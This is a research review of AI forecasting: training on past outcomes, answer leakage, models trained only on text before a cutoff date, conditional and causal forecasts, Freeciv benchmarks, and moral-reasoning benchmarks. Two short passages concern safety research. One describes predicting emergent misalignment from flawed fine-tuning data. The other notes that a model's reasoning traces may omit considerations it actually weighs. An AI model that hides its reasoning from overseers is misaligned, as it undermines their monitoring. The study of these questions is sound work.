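| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 14 billion | about 110,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 | o1: 0.202 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| Ye and colleagues | 106 billion | 1,028, most at several dates | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |
| Mantic | about 120 billion | about 10,000 | 38.6 | 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: just under 45.8 |

The first two rows give ordinary Brier scores. Ye and colleagues use the version that runs from 0 to 2. Mantic uses a Metaculus score, on which higher is better. On that scale, answering 50% on every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Answering 18.8% on every question would have scored 22.3, because most of the questions resolved as no.

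Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus. On 302 new open-ended questions, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 15 times as many parameters. Several larger models still named the right answer more often.

Most of these comparison models were not the best available. Turtel and colleagues had access to o3, which they used to check their test questions for leaks, but they compared their model only with o1. *Future-as-Label* compared its model with a larger one of the same generation, and before tuning its model had barely beaten a constant forecast of 50%. Chandak and colleagues tested on events from May to August 2025, after GPT-5.1's training cutoff, but their main comparisons were with older or smaller models. Mantic's model did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro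 at a time when the most successful tournament developers were moving to GPT-5.4.

Live tests of Lightning Rod Labs' models give stronger evidence. The company's *Foresight-32B* reports the first, on 251 Polymarket questions in July and August 2025, in which the model had a Brier score of 0.199 against 0.205 for o3. That difference could easily be luck, since Turtel and colleagues needed 1,265 questions for a difference of 0.011 to reach significance. Foresight V3 later came first on Prophet Arena, a live test run by University of Chicago researchers, ahead of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Every model there receives the same information, so a better search tool can't explain the result. Lightning Rod Labs (2026) reported in July that Foresight V3 ranked fourth on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, with 67.7 points to the superforecasters' 69.3.

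### Capability, elicitation or cheaper forecasts

Ye and colleagues ran the most useful test of where the gain comes from. They trained a model to both search and forecast, and saved the articles that it and the untuned model found. They then had several models without search tools make forecasts from each set.

| Model reading the articles | Untuned model's articles | Trained model's articles | No articles |
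|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untuned | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Replacing the untuned model's articles with the trained model's improved every score by 0.011 to 0.016, while replacing the untuned reader with the trained one improved the score by about 0.06. So roughly four-fifths of the gain came from turning the same articles into better probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had no such training, did better than the trained model with either set of articles.

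Part of this kind of gain comes from better calibration, which a simple formula can often provide without training. If a model's probabilities are off by a typical amount g, the error adds roughly g² to its Brier score. In *Future-as-Label*, training cut the average calibration error on Metaculus questions from 0.218 to 0.104, which accounts for about 0.036 of the 0.068 improvement in Brier score. The larger untuned model had a calibration error of 0.191. Reducing that error to the trained model's level would bring the larger model's Brier score from 0.211 to about 0.186, close to the trained model's 0.179. The study compares the trained model with prompting and averaging, but not with recalibration.

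By the same calculation, calibration accounts for only about 0.004 of the 0.025 that Turtel and colleagues gained in 2025. Some of the rest came from averaging seven runs, but their model had probably also become better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Fine-tuning on past outcomes mostly makes a model reason more often in ways it sometimes did already, so the gain is elicitation rather than new knowledge. The outcomes carry too little information to teach the model much. Each yes or no is at most one bit, so the 5,120 outcomes in *Future-as-Label* come to at most 640 bytes, about a hundred words of text. The model may also learn something from the news in its prompts.

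Scaffolds draw out some of the same ability that fine-tuning does. Ye and colleagues also put the untuned GLM-4.5-Air into a forecasting scaffold called BLF, which improved its score from 0.731 to 0.671 (lower is better), more than half the improvement from training. On FutureX questions, however, the scaffold improved the score by only 0.020, compared with 0.084 from training.

Mantic's scaffold researches the question and has the model describe when the event might happen under several scenarios. In Mantic's experiment, training added 7 points with the scaffold and only 3 without it. The model trained without the scaffold never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with it. A team that can afford only one should therefore probably build the scaffold.

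A fine-tuned model can also be useful because it makes different mistakes. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found had two from its own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 gave such similar forecasts that averaging them helped little. Mantic chose the combination on the test questions themselves, so the combination's advantage would probably be smaller on new questions.

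The cost saving is easier to establish. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight V4* compares the company's newest model with commercial models on Polymarket questions from early 2026, giving each the same information. At low effort, Foresight V4 scored 0.1737 (lower is better) and cost $3.30 per thousand forecasts. GPT-5 scored 0.1844 at about six times the cost, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.1783. At higher effort, Foresight V4 scored 0.1633 for about the price of GPT-5, and better calibration accounts for roughly a third of its lead over GPT-5.4 at that setting. The company chose the questions, but even equal accuracy at these prices would help a tool that has to update thousands of forecasts a day.

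### Predicting misalignment from too few examples

Training on past outcomes requires enough examples of both outcomes, and a September 2026 study had too few of one. Training a model on data with a narrow flaw, such as flattering business advice, can make it behave badly in many other ways. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this from the data before training. Each question is whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a particular bad behaviour clearly more common.

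The researchers fine-tuned one version of Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, on just the answers to 3,216 questions, of which 847 were yes. They fine-tuned another version on written reasoning. To collect it, they had the untuned Inkling attempt each question up to 20 times and kept its best attempt if the probability was on the right side of 50%. Inkling rarely predicted bad behaviour, so it produced usable reasoning for only 284 of the 847 yes cases (34%), compared with 87% of the no cases. Yes cases made up only 12% of the reasoning examples.

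The ranking score in the table is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random yes case than to a random no case. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | Ranking score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, untuned | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| Inkling, trained on bare answers | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best prompted model | 0.653 | – |
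| Scaffold with a fitted formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Training on reasoning improved the Brier score but not the ranking. The improvement means little, because the answer was yes in about 22% of the test cases, and a forecaster who always said 22% would have scored about 0.172. The model trained on bare answers clearly beat the untuned model and narrowly beat the best commercial one. Chen, Lee and colleagues note that the shortage of yes cases could explain why the reasoning version did badly, so the result doesn't show that training on reasoning is useless.

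The scaffold did much better than either. One model reads the dataset and reports on its flaws, and another scores how strongly and broadly the dataset encourages bad behaviour. A formula with four fitted weights combines these scores with how common the behaviour was in earlier cases and how often the target model already shows it. Its performance levelled off after about 1,000 training examples. With few examples, fitting four weights is much safer than adjusting a model's billions of parameters.

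### Why clean questions run out

News supplies plenty of questions, but many reveal their answers. Chandak and colleagues started with 248,321 articles and about 745,000 draft questions, and kept 52,183 questions. Even after they picked the best question from each article, more than 40% contained the answer word for word. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. *OpenForecaster*, the team's blog post, calls training data the main bottleneck for AI forecasters.

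Leaks can also come from how researchers choose the questions. For example, a set of all questions that had resolved by June 2026 might include "Will the minister resign before 2028?" That question could have resolved so early only if the minister resigned, so every question of this type in the set has the answer yes. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also made sure that every test forecast was dated after the last training outcome.

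Mantic's study lacks that protection. Its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. A model trained on events from autumn 2025 may have learned something about what happened that spring. The effect could be small, but it could still matter because the model's lead over Gemini 3 Pro was also small.

It is hard to get more questions by using older ones, because telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 Metaculus questions, some of which had resolved before the models' training data ended and the rest afterwards. The prompt told the models to use only what was known before 2023. If they could do that, they should have forecast both groups about equally well, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between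 the groups.

The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On later questions, which neither model could know about, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length avoided mentioning later events in 98.8% of their answers, yet their remaining gap was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. The instruction worked worst on politics, where it closed only a third of the gap, probably because the training data covers elections heavily.

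Clean questions must therefore come from the period after a model's training data ends. Each new model makes some old questions unusable, and the strongest models tend to have the fewest left. The Qwen3 models have no official end date for their training data, so Chandak and colleagues started their test after the models' release in April 2025. The *Future-as-Label* test starts earlier, in February 2025, so its model may have seen some of the answers, but the untuned model's poor score suggests that it remembered little. Turtel and colleagues also showed each question to the model only once, because it starts to memorise the answers on a second pass.

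The period after the cutoff is seldom longer than a year or two, so it contains no resolved questions about events five or ten years ahead. Ye and colleagues got more training examples from the same period by having the model forecast each event on several dates. This improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

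### Models that stop at a fixed date

Another remedy is to use models trained only on text from before a chosen date, which Forethought suggested funding. A model trained on text up to 1999 could forecast ten years ahead, and researchers could score its forecasts the same day.

Several teams have built small language models trained only on text from before a cutoff date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a series that includes a model with a 1999 cutoff, and acknowledges that the limit on training text makes these models weaker than current ones. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a test of 2,344 historical events to check that it knows little about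 what happened after 1913.

The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is a rough measure of foresight, because unfamiliar vocabulary can also make a description surprising.

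Keeping later text out of the training data was difficult. An earlier version of talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed, and the current one can still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Modern documents with wrong dates and old documents with later introductions or footnotes can let this information in. Scanning errors also lowered performance. With the same compute, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to 70%.

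Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides for the first stage of training their raw model to be a usable assistant. In the next stage, Claude judged the model's answers, which brought back some modern influence. The team estimates that it could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be weaker than GPT-4o, the oldest model in the Metaculus tournaments, so a method that works on it might not work on a current model. Coefficient Giving and Anthropic helped to pay for talkie, and a small team could hardly build a larger one without similar support.

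## Tests of strategic judgement: conditional, causal and long-range questions

If an accurate model forecasts that 40,000 people will be in hospital with flu next month, the health minister still doesn't know whether closing schools would lower that number, or by how much. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) argues that forecasting well doesn't by itself make a model useful for policy. A model can extend a trend correctly while relying on wrong assumptions about what drives it, and those assumptions start to matter once somebody intervenes.

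Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose distancing, which prevents the rise. One response is to forecast the outcome of each action the government might take. But the government will take only one of them, so nobody can check the other forecasts.

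Companies already sell advice of this kind. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has also worked for the British government.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome Y in the cases where X happens, written P(Y | X). A causal forecast gives the probability of Y if someone made X happen, written P(Y | do(X)). The two differ when something else makes both X and Y more likely.

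In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a forecaster at the company asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion of damage if the United States passed a law before the end of 2026 pausing the training of the most powerful models, and how likely if it didn't. The answers were 62% with the law and 8% without. The model gave the law only a 1.5% chance, and its reasoning was that Congress would act that fast only after a shock that would probably bring heavy damage with it. Read as advice, the answers could be mistaken for a prediction that the law itself would make such damage about eight times more likely.

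The following invented numbers reproduce these forecasts. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a shock, and Congress passes the law 30% of the time after a shock and 0.3% of the time otherwise, or about 1.5% overall. Suppose also that the law slightly lowers the risk whether or not a shock occurs.

| | Chance of damage with the law | Chance of damage without it |
|---|---|---|
| After a shock | 76% | 80% |
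| With no shock | 5% | 6% |
| Conditional forecast | 62% | 8% |
| Causal forecast | 7.8% | 9.0% |

When the law passes, a shock has occurred 80.6% of the time, so the conditional forecast is 0.806 × 76% + 0.194 × 5% ≈ 62%. In the causal forecast, the chance of a shock stays at 4% whatever Congress does, so the result is 0.04 × 76% + 0.96 × 5% ≈ 7.8%. Under the same beliefs, the law looks disastrous in the conditional forecast and mildly helpful in the causal one.

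Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. In this example, that means comparing 76% with 80% and 5% with 6%, so that only the law differs within each pair. Ten yes-or-no background factors would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but only a moderate amount of computing for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, though Astral Codex Ten knows of no studies of how well it works. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right factors, and the comparison stays misleading if nobody lists the shock.

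FutureSearch's remedy is to add a paragraph to the prompt that tells the model to imagine advising someone who will decide soon, and to forecast the outcome under each option separately, including how other people would react. FutureSearch restricts this to cases where one person makes the decision and supplies the context, and where the decision is near and hard to reverse. A grant to a charity fits these conditions well, but the pause law doesn't, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed that example.

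FutureSearch's evidence for the prompt is that the reasoning it produces reads like a good human adviser's. FutureSearch's accuracy record comes from ordinary forecasting questions, and a forecaster that is accurate on those could still be wrong about the effect of a grant.

### The record on conditional questions

Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasting around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The report gives no scores, sample size or list of models, so it is unclear how large the drop was or whether a better prompt would have reduced it.

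The experts expect AI systems to improve gradually at conditional questions as models get better. A year after the test, they still thought the systems were worse at these questions than top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess whether the systems were better than an average smart person. A benchmark that should give a better measure is due within a few months.

According to a later Astral Codex Ten report, Cassi replied that it was pretty confident in its conditional forecasts and was already selling them to institutions. Sales show demand, but they are weak evidence of accuracy, because a customer who chooses one option never sees what the other would have led to.

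A FutureSearch developer wrote in *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* (June 2026) that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever evaluated the accuracy of conditional forecasts. As an easy first step, the developer suggested pairing up past questions, having a model forecast one given the answer to the other, and scoring the forecast immediately. This would test conditional forecasts but not causal ones, since researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

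The same post describes an attempt to build a strategic forecast by listing scenarios. A US government order had forced Anthropic to take down its model Claude Fable, and the developer wanted to know when it would return. The developer listed four possible motives for the order, then the moves each side might make, which produced 33 linked forecasts in two days. Political leverage was the most likely motive, at less than 50%, and the other three each had more than a 10% chance. The motive was already fixed at the time of the forecasts, so asking what would follow from each one mostly avoided confusing correlation with cause.

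Some of the forecasts contradicted one another, and the developer reconciled them by hand, with Claude pointing out inconsistencies. A superforecaster who checked the conditional forecasts thought they looked very good, but when it came to whether they were good, the developer said "I don't know". The exercise shows that AI makes it easy to list scenarios, but it included no comparison with simply asking a strong model for the return date.

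### Replaying a strategy game

In Freeciv, a free computer game modelled on Civilization, several civilisations found cities, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. Researchers can load the same saved game twice, change one thing in one run, and compare the outcomes, which they can't do with real history.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used this to build a test for the Forecasting Research Institute. Computer-controlled civilisations play until turn 60, and the forecaster then gets a report of roughly 300 lines of tables and events, plus maps. In one game, the Komi have 19 cities and two of their rivals hold no territory. A typical question is how many cities the Komi will have at turn 240. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, make a change, continue the game, and score the forecast against what happens in the changed world.

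The pilot has tested two changes so far, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. All nine models forecast the changed world better when they knew about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, so they usually adjusted their forecasts in a helpful direction.

They may still have forecast badly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing. With the switch to a republic, it scored 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The model evidently coped with the conditional wording but had trouble working out what a real change would do.

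Lee and colleagues describe these results as demonstrations. The benchmark uses only 11 worlds and has no useful human standard yet. Ten people who tried 24 of the questions did about as well, on average, as they would have by giving every option equal probability.

### A stronger model or a better scaffold

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger Freeciv test, with 1,900 decision points from 475 worlds. Some questions are ordinary forecasts. Others are about hidden facts, such as how aggressive a civilisation is or how fast cities grow under the current rules. The rest are about the effects of changes. Each real change has a placebo, such as raising a civilisation's aggression by 3 instead of 90.

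They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a scaffold, which included a manual of the game's rules, formulas and typical patterns, drawn partly from 447 other worlds. With it, the model could run calculations in Python, keep notes and work through the questions in order. It still saw only what the other models saw of the world in question. On the overall score, simple reference forecasts get about 0, and an estimate of the best achievable forecasts gets 100.

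| System | Overall score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 51.2 |

GPT-6 Astra answered a smaller set of questions, on which Sol alone scored 27.5. Moving to the stronger model therefore improved the score by about 9 points, and giving the weaker one the manual and tools improved it by about 23.

The gain was very uneven. The next table covers worlds built with the same rules and difficulty setting, where the models had access to reports on every civilisation.

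| Measure | Sol | Opus 5 | Sol with manual and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting amounts, such as number of cities | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Forecasting events | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Working out hidden rules | 50% | 48% | 70% |
| Direction of a change's effect | 63% | 65% | 76% |
| Size of a change's effect | −0.60 | −0.08 | 0.13 |

The forecasting rows measure improvement over a simple reference, such as extending the recent trend. On these ordinary questions the scaffold did little that a better model couldn't do, and GLM-5.3 also scored 0.37 on amounts with no help. Tournaments made up of ordinary questions may therefore understate what a scaffold can add to strategic advice. FutureSearch's results on 2,386 past questions are typical of ordinary forecasting. Moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 gained 0.011, and combining several agents' forecasts gained a further 0.005.

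The size of an effect has its own score:

1 − (sum of |predicted effect − actual effect|) / (sum of |actual effects|)

If a civilisation loses four military units because of a change and the model predicts a loss of ten, the score is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. Predicting no effect scores 0. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, so they would have scored higher by always predicting no effect. They also changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. A strategy tool with this fault would exaggerate the effect of whatever option its user asked about.

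Li and colleagues tested the manual and tools together, so their main comparison can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of extra computation. Two smaller experiments help a little. Study notes alone raised the effect-size score of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by 0.24, so knowing how the game works helps on its own. In the other experiment, models reasoned freely, filled in a table of intermediate states before answering, or wrote a small simulator of the game that ran 50 times. Sol did best with the simulator, though on only 30 decision points. The table helped stronger models more, which suggests that capability and this kind of scaffolding reinforce each other.

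The simulator is fairly close to the scenario planning that Forethought proposes, in which a system plays out a situation hundreds of times and counts the outcomes. But Freeciv has exact formulas for city growth and research, and nobody has comparable formulas for Chinese industrial policy. The scaffold's benefits also carried over only partly to Freeciv worlds with different rules, maps and difficulty. There, Sol got the direction of an effect right 69% of the time on its own and 65% with the manual and tools, although the scaffold still improved its estimates of size.

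Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 between scores on their Freeciv test and four real-world forecasting leaderboards, with each correlation based on four to six models. They also found that, for the same models, an index of general capability tracked three of the four leaderboards more closely than the Freeciv scores did. Freeciv is useful mainly because it can score causal questions, and it is unknown how well skill at those questions carries over to real-world ones.

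### Judging the advice itself

A strategy tool can forecast well and still give bad advice. Li and colleagues therefore had four models advise a Freeciv-playing AI agent whose own ability stayed the same. They compared the resulting plans with ones the agent had revised by itself, running each plan four times for 20 turns.

Advice from Sol raised the player's score by 1.40 and advice from Opus 5 raised it by 1.28. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting, but its advice lowered the score by 0.66. This comparison is only suggestive because it covers just four advisers, and the gains over longer stretches of play were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

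In one case, the player had read a conditional probability of losing a city as a certainty. Opus corrected the mistake and had the player spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended a tax rise to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player lost research as a result. Both cases depended on judging what an opponent intended and what the player would give up by taking a precaution.

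Having a model judge the plans would take much less computation than playing them out. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) tested this in Freeciv by showing six models pairs of positions and asking which would lead to the better final score. The models were right 77% to 82% of the time when the position that was ahead finished with the better score, but only 26% to 34% of the time, well below chance, when it finished with the worse one. Cases where the position that was ahead finished worse made up 55% of the total in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last. The paper proposes training a judge on replays, which requires a world that people can replay.

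Ratings of reasoning have a related problem. Besides scoring accuracy, FutureSearch ranks forecasters' explanations on ten dimensions of strategic reasoning. The ranking measures how prominent each dimension is in an explanation, so an explanation can rank highly for discussing an opponent's motives even if it gets them wrong.

Some real causal questions also have known answers. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) uses 1,459 questions about effects reported in 36 economics papers, and tests each model only on a period after its training data ended. Every model gets the same instructions, so the study compares models but not scaffolds. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) sets three conditions for a direct test of how well a model predicts a person's response to an action: someone assigns the action, a real person responds, and the researchers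 score a forecast of the response. In one group of nine studies, only two scored forecasts that met these conditions.

### Forecasts far ahead

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable general models tended to be less accurate on some long-range questions. The models gave five estimates for each quantity, ranging from low to high. In Freeciv, the correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead.

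The same reversal appeared in American measles data from 1928 to 1962, where the correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 at twenty weeks. More capable models noticed that growth was accelerating and raised their high estimates to match, but then growth stopped. When growth was linear, more capable models did better even if a crash followed. Yes-or-no questions hide the problem because their scoring has no extra penalty for being wrong by a factor of a thousand, so more capable models also did better on them in Freeciv.

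Simple prompts didn't reliably fix this. Telling the models that the trend might or might not continue made little difference for Covid-19 or hyperinflation. Naming the country and start date solved the problem for Covid-19, but naming the country didn't help with hyperinflation, even though the models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

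The model identified the scenario that mattered but gave it no weight. A scaffold that made it forecast each scenario separately and then combine the forecasts might do better, and a one-line warning does not test that idea well.

Questions about the coming decades are harder because, as Sempere (2023) points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, forecasters get few chances to predict, check and improve. Habits that work over months may also mislead over decades. For example, expecting things to change more slowly than people think is useful for next month but perhaps harmful for the next ten years. Astral Codex Ten mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but the forecasters were people. Training models only on old text could eventually make it possible to test AI systems over such horizons.

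Astral Codex Ten reports that, on whether respiratory infections would halve by 2040, a second AI system gave 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7% and within the human superforecaster's range. These forecasts have no score yet, and their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because all three forecasters probably started from similar information and could easily be wrong together.

Adding a condition makes a long-range question even harder to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. To check this, someone would have to repeat the trial, get that result, and then wait years to count outbreaks.

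### Forecasting AI progress

Long-range forecasts about AI itself would be the most useful ones for people working on AI policy, but forecasters have a poor record on them. Astral Codex Ten writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. As an example, it cites their forecast in summer 2026 that AI had a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year.

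Predictions of when AI will match the best human forecasters have followed the same pattern. The commentator Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated the trend in October 2025 and projected parity for late 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that parity was likely the following July. Even the AI Futures Project, known for expecting fast progress, moved its forecasts earlier within three months in spring 2026. One member's median date for automated coding had previously been late 2029.

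Some experts see no special failure here. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and the misses aren't independent. The chance of five independent 5% events all happening is 1 in 3.2 million. If all five forecasts depended on one mistaken belief about the general speed of progress, the chance could be closer to 1 in 20. The other view is that the usual method fails for AI. Good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly, but people who reason from a big idea, such as the regular gains from more computing power, may forecast AI better.

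Prompting a forecasting system to assume fast progress doesn't solve this. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that the system then raises every AI-related estimate without working out the implications. Adding a rule about trends wouldn't solve it either. Distrusting accelerating growth would have improved the forecasts for measles and hyperinflation but worsened those for AI progress. The model has to judge why a particular trend is growing and what could stop it.

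### Reasoning, scenarios or scoring

The main thing missing for real strategic decisions is a way to score answers. Cassi and Mantic have paying customers but no published score for their conditional advice, and FutureSearch judges its decision forecasts by reading the reasoning. Without a way to score answers, a team can't tell whether a stronger model, a longer list of scenarios or a better prompt has improved its advice. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that clients tend to ask about new situations with little data, unlike many benchmark questions.

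In tests scored by Freeciv, scaffolding has raised scores more than using a newer model has, but no published Freeciv result separates the effect of reasoning ability from that of listing scenarios. Li and colleagues' scaffold combined a manual, calculation and extra steps, while Lee and colleagues compared models without varying the scaffold. Work on scenario scaffolds outside the game is at an early stage. *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, by Wen and Gui, describes one that turns an event into branching timelines and records the probability of each branch, so a reader can at least see which scenario went wrong.

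The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Li and colleagues spent about $2,500 on commercial models, and used 3,600 hours of GPU time for open models and 5,000 processor hours to run the game. They have also published their evaluation code. A small team could give the same questions to an older and a newer model, each with no help, with the manual only, with a list of scenarios only, and with both. Even a clear result might not apply to real governments, because the game's civilisations follow fixed rules, while a foreign government may change its plans once it learns what its rival is doing.

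## Tests of moral and philosophical reasoning

Researchers can't replay a nurse's decision to lie to a frightened patient the way they can reload a Freeciv game to see what a change does, and a replay wouldn't show whether the lie was right. When they test moral and philosophical reasoning, they therefore score something other than the answer. They count the relevant considerations a response covers, check whether a model treats equivalent cases alike, have experts grade an argument, or ask readers which advice they prefer. Bad advice can do well on any of these measures, often because it sounds convincing.

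### Counting considerations

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and had 53 experts in moral philosophy write a marking scheme for each. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, for instance on whether to eat a bad meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In others, an AI system must decide what to do, for instance whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The schemes contain 23,018 criteria in total, weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, marks whether each response meets each criterion.

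In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response did not point out that players who rely on a tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament. GPT-5-mini's response made this connection. Across all dilemmas, the models met about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on weighing considerations against one another.

Chiu and colleagues mainly scored the thinking trace, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. The middle-sized model did best in the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, and the smallest did best in three others. Scores were nearly unrelated to results on four well-known benchmarks of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22.

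Length explains some of this. Smaller models tend to write out more steps, and every extra step is another chance to meet a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore published a second score:

score × 1,000 / average length in characters

With this correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families. But the correction is so severe that a model whose responses average 4,000 characters can't score above 25 out of 100, however good they are. Because the uncorrected score rewards long answers and the corrected one rewards short answers, neither ranking measures moral reasoning alone.

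Thinking traces are also becoming a worse guide to how a model reasons. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could weigh a consideration without mentioning it in the trace, so the judge couldn't count it. In any case, users mostly read the final response, and the uncorrected trace scores correlated at only 0.21 with the final response scores.

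Telling a model which moral theory to use had uneven effects. In a set of 150 dilemmas, the models met about 65% of the criteria when told to reason as Kantians or utilitarians, and 58% when told to reason as followers of Aristotle's virtue ethics. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28% and Qwen3-235B scored 75%. A team that wants an adviser in a particular tradition can't assume that a prompt instruction will produce one.

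### Is the low score the model's fault?

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that poor elicitation and badly worded criteria explain most of the shortfall. They had models write a marking scheme for a dilemma, as the philosophers had done, and measured how much of the philosophers' scheme each model's covered.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Model's own marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
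| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Asking Llama 3.1 8B to list considerations instead of giving an ordinary answer raised its score by 33 points, while the gap between it and Opus 4.6 on ordinary answers was 17. This is weak evidence of a large elicitation gap, because a list of considerations isn't advice. Someone deciding whether to move an ageing parent into a care home needs to know which considerations outweigh which. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing points shows knowledge and that organising them into a sound answer is a different ability. Very small models name the relevant considerations almost as well as large ones, so naming them is probably easy.

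They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke *MoReBench*'s rule that a criterion should describe what most good responses would include. Some required a response to make a point "honestly", and others combined two requirements. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained 17 to 21 points. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, just behind Opus 4.6 at 90.2.

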